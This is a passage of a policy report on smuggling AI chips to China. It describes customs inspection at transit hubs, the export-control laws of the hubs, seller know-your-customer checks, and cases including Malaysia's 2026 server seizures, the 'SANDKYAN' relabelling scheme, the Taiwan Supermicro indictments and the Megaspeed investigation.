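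Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The $13.4 million of shipments that C4ADS found would buy about 360 H100s at $37,500 each, or roughly one for every 800 in Epoch AI's lowest figure. The comparison is rough because some of the shipments contained older, cheaper chips, but the share would be well below 1% at any reasonable price.

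## Checking declarations and cargo at the hub

Customs officers in a hub can open a crate before it leaves, which outside researchers cannot do. They have to decide quickly whether to inspect a shipment, because air cargo may spend less than a day at the airport. At first they know little more than what the shipper declared.

### From the waybill to the crate

Take an officer at Kuala Lumpur's airport and a consignment due to fly to Hong Kong. Procedures vary between countries, but a full check has six steps:

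1. Read the advance cargo data. Airlines and forwarders send customs an electronic summary before the flight. The international standard for air cargo asks for the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, the number of packages, the gross weight, a description and the house waybill number. It doesn't ask for the value.
2. Score the risk. Software compares the summary with a list of warning signs and with each trader's history, and picks out a small share of consignments.
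3. Request documents. The officer asks the forwarder for the invoice, packing list, export permit and manufacturer's data sheet, and checks that they agree on the model, quantity and buyer.
4. Open the crate. An X-ray can show that a box of "cables" contains rack-mounted machines, but an AI server and an older server may look much the same. Somebody has to unpack it.
5. Identify the accelerator. The model number on the chassis is usually enough. If the labels are missing or doubtful, a technician can examine the boards inside, or start the machine and read the model from its software.
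6. Hold or release the goods. The officer needs a legal ground to keep them. Without one, the server leaves on the next flight, though customs can still note its serial number and tell other authorities.

Most consignments leave after risk scoring without any officer reading the invoice. Goods on a through waybill are harder to check, because the seller and buyer may both be in other countries and the forwarder at the airport may not have the invoice.

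### Warning signs and false alarms

| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The description doesn't fit the weight or value | The shipper may be hiding what the goods are | A clerk chose a vague term or the wrong code |
| The exporter is new or has never sold computers | Smugglers can replace a company that customs has noticed | New data-centre businesses also have no history |
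| The goods arrive and leave within days | Nobody can have installed and used them | Distributors resell quickly, and owners return faulty machines |
| The consignee is only a freight forwarder | The real buyer doesn't appear in the data | Forwarders often receive goods for their customers |

The weight and value test works best when a shipper lies about what the goods are but declares their true value. Thirty eight-chip servers weigh about 3.9 tonnes. If they are worth $12.2 million, as a shipment that Malaysia seized in October 2026 was, their value is more than $3,000 a kilogram, far too much for ordinary electrical parts. But a shipper who also declared a false value of $200,000 would reduce that to a believable $51 a kilogram. The officer can't do this calculation for a transit shipment with no declared value. Thirty crates of identical weight might still look odd if they were declared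 as small components, though not as transformers or motors.

False alarms limit how many warning signs customs can act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport handles 100,000 consignments of electronics a year and that 50 contain smuggled AI servers. A scoring system that flags 80% of those 50 and 1% of the rest would flag 40 smuggled consignments and about 1,000 lawful ones. Officers would have to search roughly three consignments a day, and one search in 26 would find smuggled servers. If the system flagged 5% of lawful consignments instead, officers would have to search almost 14 a day to find the same 40.

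Random searches would do much worse. Opening 1,000 of the 100,000 consignments at random would find a smuggled one about every two years. Customs therefore depends on good targeting or tip-offs.

### What each hub's law covers

An officer who finds eight H100s in a crate has identified the goods, but whether customs can keep them depends on the hub's own law.

| Hub | Main law | Re-export | Transit and transshipment | Free zones | Whose controls |
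|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in customs' practice | Its own, but a permit application must include the origin country's re-export licence |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Yes | Yes, with exemptions for some goods on through waybills | Yes, with similar exemptions | Its own |
| Hong Kong | Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations | Yes, and imports need a licence too | Transshipment yes; goods that stay on board only if they are especially sensitive | No separate zones, since the whole territory is a free port | Its own |
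| United Arab Emirates | Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own, with a promise of closer alignment with the United States |

Each of the four laws controls a list of strategic goods and has a catch-all clause for unlisted goods that a trader knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction. The lists mostly follow those of international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The American thresholds for AI chips did not come from these groups, so a server can need a US licence without being on the hub's list.

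An older Wassenaar entry for powerful computers may cover some AI servers anyway. It is based on 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. By a rough calculation, a server with eight H100s scores about 245, well above the threshold of 70. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s scores only about 9, because Nvidia cut back 64-bit arithmetic in that chip. An officer relying on this entry could therefore hold the H100 server but would have to release the B300 server, even though it is better for AI.

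The governments describe their duties differently. Singapore is not legally bound to enforce unilateral US export controls, as Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* explains. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, has said that a false statement in Singapore about where restricted goods are going can still be an offence there, and the country has brought fraud charges on that basis. Hong Kong's government says it carries out United Nations sanctions but has no authority to act on other countries' unilateral ones. The Emirates agreed with the White House in May 2025 to align their security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. This political commitment doesn't by itself authorise a customs officer in Dubai to apply the EAR.

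Malaysia has moved furthest towards the American position. In 2024 its home minister said the country recognised only United Nations sanctions. By November 2026 the government was telling data centres to comply with US chip rules, CNA reported. It had also said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, according to Teoh.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips. The ministry used the catch-all clause in section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act because the chips were not on Malaysia's control list. It described the change as closing a regulatory gap, according to Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments*.

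The trader first sends the ministry a form at least 30 days before the goods move. The ministry replies by email, and if it requires a permit, the trader applies for one. The application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification. The technical limits largely copy the American ones, and Malaysia's code 3U090 has the same scope as ECCN 3A090, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. An officer can therefore use the same data sheet to apply either rule.

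The ministry's announcement covers US-origin chips whatever their purpose, while its legal directive covers chips from any country, but only if the trader knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. As the law firm Rahmat Lim points out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), on a plain reading of the directive, a trader with no reason to suspect such a link doesn't have to notify anyone. A server on its way to an online retailer in Hangzhou would therefore need a permit under the announcement but might not need one under the directive.

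The government seems to be following the broader version. Customs treats a missing permit as a ground for seizure, and Malaysia has notified the World Trade Organization of a licensing scheme for exports of advanced AI chips (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). A defendant could still argue that the law requires a suspected weapons link. Amendments might settle the question, and *MITI directive on export, transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips* mentions proposals to change the Act in 2026.

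Someone who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. A company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (almost $5 million). The limits are halved for someone who breaks it unknowingly.

### Thirty servers declared as electrical components

On 15 October 2026 customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. The shipper had declared them as electrical components and had no permit, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

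The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that the June servers had no permits either. Customs is investigating these suspicions and has called in a Malaysian company that helped with the October shipment. It has not named the countries of origin or destination.

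Officials have not said what prompted the October inspection either. If they already knew of the syndicate, they may have been watching a company or address from an earlier case. The seizure would then provide little evidence about whether risk scoring can find a group unknown to customs.

According to *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* in Tom's Hardware, the authorities have seized $25 million worth of chips in cases linked to the syndicate. The June and October shipments account for about that much, so either the other three attempts yielded little or nothing, or the total excludes them. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, so the later shipment probably contained newer or better-equipped machines.

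Customs said that the syndicate chose Malaysia as a transit stop "to ensure there would be no restrictions imposed" on the next leg. That would have been a reasonable expectation before July 2025, because these chips generally needed no Malaysian permit until then.

### Nvidia boards relabelled "SANDKYAN"

The Houston case began with purchases inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

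The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court documents. In the first, Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board holds up to eight accelerators, so the order may have contained as many as 480. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, and nobody stopped them in any of those three places.

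The second order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 accelerators, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first part in Atlanta in February 2025. The published accounts don't explain why the agents chose that shipment.

The network then changed its method. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, directed workers at New York-area warehouses to cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The boards then allegedly left for Canada as "adapters". Investigators counted five rounds of relabelling. Gong and a second defendant, Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

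An officer looking for Nvidia's name won't find it on a relabeled board, and covering the barcode hides the number that would connect the board to its first buyer, but the board itself is unchanged. Prosecutors say the smugglers' inspectors later checked some "SANDKYAN" boxes by comparing the contents with photographs of boards that still had Nvidia labels. Customs officers could do the same with reference pictures if they had a reason to open the box.

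In May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia accelerators in New Jersey warehouses that were bound for China, and sent in an undercover agent two days later. They secretly removed the goods, and the network apparently believed that thieves had taken them. Somebody connected to the buyer offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the goods. Yuan allegedly organised the team that inspected the boxes before the payment. When three trucks came to collect the goods on 28 May, agents detained the shipment again.

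### The servers that left Taiwan

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. They charged a ninth person in a related case about company funds. The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's. According to the indictment, the buyers claimed they would install all 130 servers in a Taiwanese data centre, but it lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them.

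Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the routes:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 |
| Declared for Japan but stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities in the last group and stopped the export, according to Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors have not said publicly what the irregularities were. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reported that when prosecutors detained the first three suspects in May, they alleged that the export declarations gave a false name for the goods and a false destination in Northeast Asia. Coast guard officers working for the prosecutors seized 50 servers in searches that week, most likely from the same group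 of 56.

Customs may not deserve all the credit. Supermicro said that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. The investigation also came a couple of months after the US charged a co-founder of the company.

The eight servers that went through Japan show that a declared destination can be accurate without revealing where the goods will end up. Prosecutors say some of the defendants had set up a company there, so a declaration naming Japan gave the correct first stop and a company that existed. Customs could not count on the broker to report the scheme either. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists the head of a customs clearance company among the accused.

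Customs stopped 43% of the servers in this case, but that figure is not evidence of the usual interception rate, because schemes are more likely to end in an indictment when officials stop a shipment. If all 130 servers had got through, the scheme might never have become public.

The head of the buying company, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers. Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes* describes this as profit. If so, the profit was about $286,000 per server, not much less than the $312,500 value prosecutors gave one in May. Fines would have to be very large, or interceptions frequent, to make that trade unattractive.

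Domino Theory also points out that exporting advanced chips to China is not a criminal offence in Taiwan. The prosecutors therefore had to base their case on the use of false documents and the employees' breach of their duties to their companies. A seller who had described the goods and the buyer truthfully would have been much harder to charge in Taiwan, but could still have been liable under US law.

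### What a permit adds

Malaysia's permit rule lets a local officer check a shipment without having to interpret American law. All Eyes on Wagner found shipment records from early 2025 in which a forwarder declared an "A100 GPU baseboard" on a flight from Malaysia to China. At the time, an officer would have had to work out whether the EAR prohibited the shipment and whether Malaysian law gave any power to stop it. Now the officer can ask for the permit. If there isn't one, the shipment is an offence in Malaysia under the ministry's reading of the rule, and prosecutors don't need to prove that the chips reached China.

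Permits also make lawful movements visible. If the ministry published the number of servers leaving under permit and their destinations, analysts could subtract them from the hub balance and from China's reported imports. But permits would delay honest companies. A 30-day notice period is long for a data centre returning a faulty machine. Until November 2026, some legal shipments, such as a sale to an ordinary Singaporean buyer, also needed no US licence, so the owner had none to attach.

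Smugglers don't apply for permits, so the number of applications doesn't indicate how much they ship. If they misdescribe their goods, as the shippers did in both 2026 seizures, customs will depend more on cargo weights, company histories and tips.

The larger gap is in tracking imports. The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, and the government has no full record of who received them. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that this made the American rules hard to enforce and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With those names and the machines' serial numbers, an officer could check whether a server at the airport was supposed to be in a data centre in Johor.

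BIS should soon have much of this information for new deliveries under its November 2026 rule, but the US government would have to agree to share it. Servers that arrived before November 2026 would be missing from the list unless Nvidia and the server makers supplied their sales records.

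## Checking who the buyer is before the sale

A seller learns the buyer's name before customs does, and can refuse the order before the servers leave the factory. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is an inquiry into a buyer's identity, owners, business and plans. Banks have done these checks for decades, mainly to prevent money laundering. For AI servers, the companies that sell them do the checks, and they lose the order if they find a problem.

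### From the order to a decision

Suppose an eight-month-old company in Singapore orders 64 eight-chip H100 servers for $19.2 million, for delivery to a data centre in Johor. The company and the order are invented. The seller could check it as follows:

1. Identify the legal entity. Get its business licence and company-register extract, and compare the address, directors and any earlier names with its website and order form.
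2. Trace the owners. Go up through each holding company to the beneficial owners, the people who in the end own or control the buyer, and find out where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.
3. Screen the names and addresses of everyone involved, including the consignee and freight forwarder, against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties.
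4. Test the order. Ask what the servers are for, who is paying and where they will run, and compare the answers with accounts, bank details and the data-centre lease.
5. Get the buyer's signed statement about the use, the user and any re-export.
6. Settle each warning sign with evidence and keep a record. If one remains, refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence.

Here, the screening finds no match, but the other steps raise three questions. The buyer's only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, whose own shareholders are not public. The buyer has $50,000 of capital, and most of the money comes from a customer's $15 million deposit. The data centre confirms that it has reserved 500 kilowatts, but the 64 servers need about 830 kilowatts (10 each, plus 30% for cooling), so the reserved power would run only 38 of them.

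Each question might have a good answer. Investors use offshore companies for tax reasons, new cloud companies often pay for hardware with customers' deposits, and a second hall may open in the spring. The seller can ask for the shareholder register, the depositor's name and the construction schedule, then ship 38 servers and hold the rest until the hall is ready. If the buyer won't name its owners, the seller should not go ahead with the sale, because an unknown parent could be Chinese, in which case even the first server needs a licence.

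Today, unless the buyer was headquartered in the US, the seller would need a licence for this order anyway and would have to answer the same questions in the application.

### What counts as knowing

Many duties under the EAR depend on what the seller knows about the goods' use, user and destination. Under BIS's guidance in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller can normally rely on a customer's statements and repeat them in its export papers. Once the seller notices a warning sign, or "red flag", it must look into the suspicious circumstances.

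A seller can't escape this duty by avoiding information, which BIS calls self-blinding. For example, managers may not tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they plan to use the goods. If a salesperson deletes a buyer's email that mentions a data centre in Shenzhen, BIS can still treat the company as having known about the data centre, even if the compliance department never saw the email.

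Banks face a similar standard. According to the law firm Davis Polk, BIS may treat a bank as knowing about a violation if the bank finances a deal despite possible warning signs. A bank can often see who is really paying, while the server maker may not be able to.

The seller's state of mind matters less if it needed a licence for its own sale and didn't have one. BIS can then impose a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction's value, even for an honest mistake. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation and carries prison terms and fines. Squire Patton Boggs' *Addressing the Increasing Risks of US Export Controls/Sanctions in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2025) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation.

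### BIS's warning signs for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) added 11 warning signs to the agency's general list. The table combines some of them, and its right-hand column gives examples of evidence a seller could accept.

| Warning sign | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or has received many more since | Contracts, funding and building plans that explain the growth |
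| The address is a home, a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company | A lease for the site where the servers will run |
| The company is barely present online, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | References from known suppliers, tax records |
| The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | Proof of separate premises, owners and staff |
| The installation site is unknown, or the location of the parent's headquarters is unclear | Register extracts up to the ultimate parent |
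| The consignee is a forwarder, mail centre, bank or other business with no need for so many chips | The user's name, and its contract with the consignee |
| The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence | The licence |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | A written confirmation and a site visit |
| A cloud company can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Its customer list and its own checks on them |

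The first row covers nearly every growing customer. A company that bought no such chips before October 2022 matches one sign, and one that did and has since greatly increased its orders matches another. The AI boom began after that date, so a seller who refused everyone in the first row would have almost nobody left to sell to. The row is useful mainly in combination with other signs, such as a virtual office or a missing parent company.

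The guidance also recommends seven steps, including checking when the company was founded, telling new customers about the US licence rules before doing business, and asking the data centre to confirm that the user is allowed to operate there. BIS considers an on-site visit or an independent auditor good practice. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power for about 1,000 eight-chip servers, not counting cooling.

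When BIS published the guidance, a cloud company could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers without a licence. A company that disclosed such customers would therefore have matched the last sign in the table, but it could have avoided suspicion by lying about them. BIS was concerned that training AI models for Chinese companies might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership among their customers.

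### Janford Realtor

BIS's general list of warning signs has long included orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. In a similar case involving AI chips, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send Nvidia accelerators to China. Two of them controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never been involved in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice.

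Prosecutors allege that the group used Janford as a front to buy the accelerators and exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents disrupted two more attempts, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The indictment describes routes through Malaysia and Thailand, and more than $3.8 million in transfers from China.

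A supplier could have spotted the mismatch from the company's name. That would have been a reason to ask questions but not necessarily to refuse the sale, because property companies own many data centres. The supplier could then have asked which building the accelerators were for, and a company without any property would have struggled to answer.

Checking the buyer depends on the supplier wanting to know who the buyer is. In the Janford case, one of the four defendants ran an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the accelerators, so prosecutors believe the supplier took part in the scheme. The sale was also between two American companies and needed no export licence. The case illustrates why BIS applies several of its warning signs to domestic customers.

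A smuggler can easily give the buying company a more plausible name. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business as having low effectiveness. The rating is their judgement rather than a measured detection rate, but it's plausible, since a company that lists its business as "cloud services" could justify buying any number of servers.

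### Why a new company passes list screening

Screening software compares names and addresses with those of parties the government has already identified. A newly registered company won't match unless it reuses a listed party's name or address. Registering a company costs a few hundred dollars in many hubs, far less than the tens of thousands a smuggler hopes to make on each server, so the owners can register another when BIS lists the first.

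Subsidiaries can cause the same problem, because a listed company may own a buyer whose name is not on the list. BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to deal with this. According to the Federal Register's summary, the rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies own a total of at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

For example, if two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a buyer, the rule covers the buyer. Restrictions can also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the buyer, both the holding company and the buyer are restricted, even though the listed company's economic share in the buyer is only 30% (60% × 50%). A seller who checked only the buyer's direct shareholders would miss the listed company.

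BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns it. For AI accelerators, the separate headquarters test still requires a licence if the ultimate parent is in China, even if the parent is unlisted.

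Both tests require the seller to know who the owners are. Singapore companies must keep a register of the people who control them, but outsiders can't inspect it, so the seller has to ask. The buyer can name a nominee, a person who holds shares for somebody else. Specialised software can search filings in several countries for shared directors, addresses and shareholders. Avellar and Grunewald rate these enhanced KYC checks as medium in effectiveness, and point out that they can't serve as ongoing monitoring. A Chinese company could acquire the buyer within a month of the sale, and the checks would miss it.

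The exemption for American companies gives buyers a new reason to lie about who owns them. A buyer in Malaysia can avoid the licence requirement by claiming to have a parent company in California, so the seller now has to verify an American parent as carefully as it would look for a Chinese one.

### Who is responsible along the chain

Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte, and many buy from resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a chain in which a few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world. Distributors rarely sell to the final user.

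Each company checks its own customer. Nvidia screens the server maker, the server maker screens the distributor, and the distributor screens the reseller. All three customers may be real businesses with clean records, and only the reseller meets the buyer that will send the servers to China. To close this gap, BIS recommends that sellers ask customers who resell for the next customer's name and address, and for a promise to pass on the EAR requirements. But resellers may not want to give a supplier their customer list, since the supplier could sell to those customers directly.

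Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the goods. A reseller that ships a server to China without a licence is liable under the EAR, even if it is a foreign company that has never done business in the United States. The reseller has the clearest liability of these companies but is often the hardest to punish. BIS can fine it or cut it off from US goods, but an arrest depends on prosecutors and usually on another country's willingness to extradite.

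The EAR often don't apply to foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the November 2026 rule, re-exporters can't rely on this exception if they know the chips will be used in a data centre covered by the new restrictions.

These checks depend on the seller's staff being honest. In the Taiwanese case over 130 Supermicro servers, the accused include Nvidia and Supermicro staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors accredited by BIS review how exporters carry out KYC checks. An auditor could at least notice that a salesperson had approved a customer whose data centre didn't have enough electricity to run what it ordered.

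### Megaspeed's purchases and the missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rents Nvidia hardware to Chinese customers, is the largest known buyer about which these questions have arisen. It was founded in 2023 and won a sought-after approval from Nvidia within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

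C4ADS, citing press reports, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts them at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, for more than 136,000 accelerators. That is roughly $34,000 per accelerator, which is a normal price when it includes the accelerator's share of the server cost.

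Many of the servers went to Malaysia, where Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports servers for its own use in rented data centres. All 136,000 accelerators would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, at 10 kilowatts for every eight. A seller could have compared the power needed with the company's data-centre leases at each order.

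Nvidia's audit reportedly found only about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 would have cost about $1.7 billion at the average price. There are several possible explanations besides diversion:

- The accelerators were in warehouses, as Nvidia said after further visits. Outsiders can't check this without a count for each site.
- The two totals cover different periods. The import figure runs to November 2025, and any deliveries after Nvidia's inspection would be missing from its count.
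- The import records contain duplicates or miscounted units.
- Megaspeed lawfully sold or transferred some of the hardware to another company.

Deliveries that Nvidia did not count could explain much of the gap. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after June 2025, when Nvidia had stopped selling to it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price, that would be about 23,000 accelerators, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. If the import total included all of these and Nvidia's count included none, they would explain almost half the gap.

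It is unclear how the later chips got through. They may have come from orders that a server maker had already accepted, or from a reseller with its own stock. In either case, Nvidia's decision to stop selling would not have stopped deliveries immediately.

### Who owned and financed the company

Unlicensed sales could have been unlawful under the headquarters test if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, even if every accelerator is still in Malaysia. C4ADS describes a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would not show that the ultimate parent was Chinese, so the finding justifies asking for more documents but does not establish a violation.

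The company's names are another clue. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). 7Road is also the name of a Chinese online-games company, so a seller who looked up earlier names, as in the first step of the procedure, would have had a reason to ask about a connection. But an existing business under another name could also help explain why Nvidia approved a supposedly new company in four days.

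Sellers and officials also had trouble establishing who ran Megaspeed. Singapore's government describes Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and as one of its key controllers. Singapore police concluded that Huang knowingly gave them inaccurate information to play down that role. According to Stanciuc, a lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as Huang had claimed. Sellers who use a questionnaire may not get more accurate answers about control than the police did, even though the police have the power to question executives.

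More recently, Reuters reviewed Megaspeed records that show $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware deals, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The records also show $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba and an $804 million order of GB300 hardware from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023. The $13.3 billion can't simply replace the $4.6 billion import figure, because a deal may not lead to a delivery.

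The deposits would explain how a young company could afford so much hardware. They are consistent with a lawful rental business, in which Alibaba pays in advance for computing power from servers in Malaysia, but also with a sale disguised as a rental. A seller who knew of the deposits should therefore have asked for the rental contract and checked where the servers were running.

### The investigations

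In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited Megaspeed that month with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

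Singapore had started its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes the inquiry in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), and says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through the BIS visit on 24 June. By then, the two governments' investigations of the company had overlapped for about four months.

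According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the goods entering the Singapore market. Police needed the supplier's records to find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than the companies had declared. The ministry complains that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 have produced little. A seller's KYC file can therefore be important evidence long after the sale, but foreign police may not be able to get it.

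In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. Huang, the former chief executive, was given a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. In other cases between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud over server purchases.

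Malaysia has been more cautious. Chuah reports that Megaspeed had pointed to checks by the Malaysian trade ministry. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that the ministry called these routine monitoring visits and denied that it had cleared the company. Such visits are therefore not proof to a seller that a customer is honest.

No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law and has cooperated with inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators. If the firm publishes serial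 numbers and locations, and an outside auditor confirms them, the census could settle most of the dispute about the missing 50,000.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The agency cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had taken place. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that applications should be denied. Listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for machines they already have (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

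The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A search for Megaspeed's name on the Entity List would have found nothing while the company was buying most of its hardware. Four of the seven listed companies, including Speedmatrix, don't have "Megaspeed" in their names. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, a new subsidiary would not be on the list either, though in Singapore or Malaysia it would need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

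### Criticism of Nvidia's checks

According to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence by early October 2026. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia approved a newly founded company within days, sold it billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and cut it off only after federal investigators asked for its records.

Nvidia says that it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed and that its policy is to comply with export rules. The decision may have been voluntary, since the official statement mentions no order to stop. But Nvidia made it a month after the records request, so it is little evidence that the company's own screening had found a problem.

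The four-day approval is harder to judge. BIS did not publish its warning signs for AI chips until 2025, and approval as a business partner may have been separate from export screening. It is more important to know what Nvidia asked about the company's owners and data centres in later years, as the orders grew, but the internal records that would show this are not public.

A second dispute concerns Nvidia's contacts with the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department, which fits the official account that prosecutors took over. Agencies often step back when a case becomes criminal, but Nvidia could still have intervened earlier.

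Senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce for records of any such contact, with a deadline of 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Senator Pete Ricketts wants Commerce to explain why the listing took so long when the State, Treasury and War Departments supported it.

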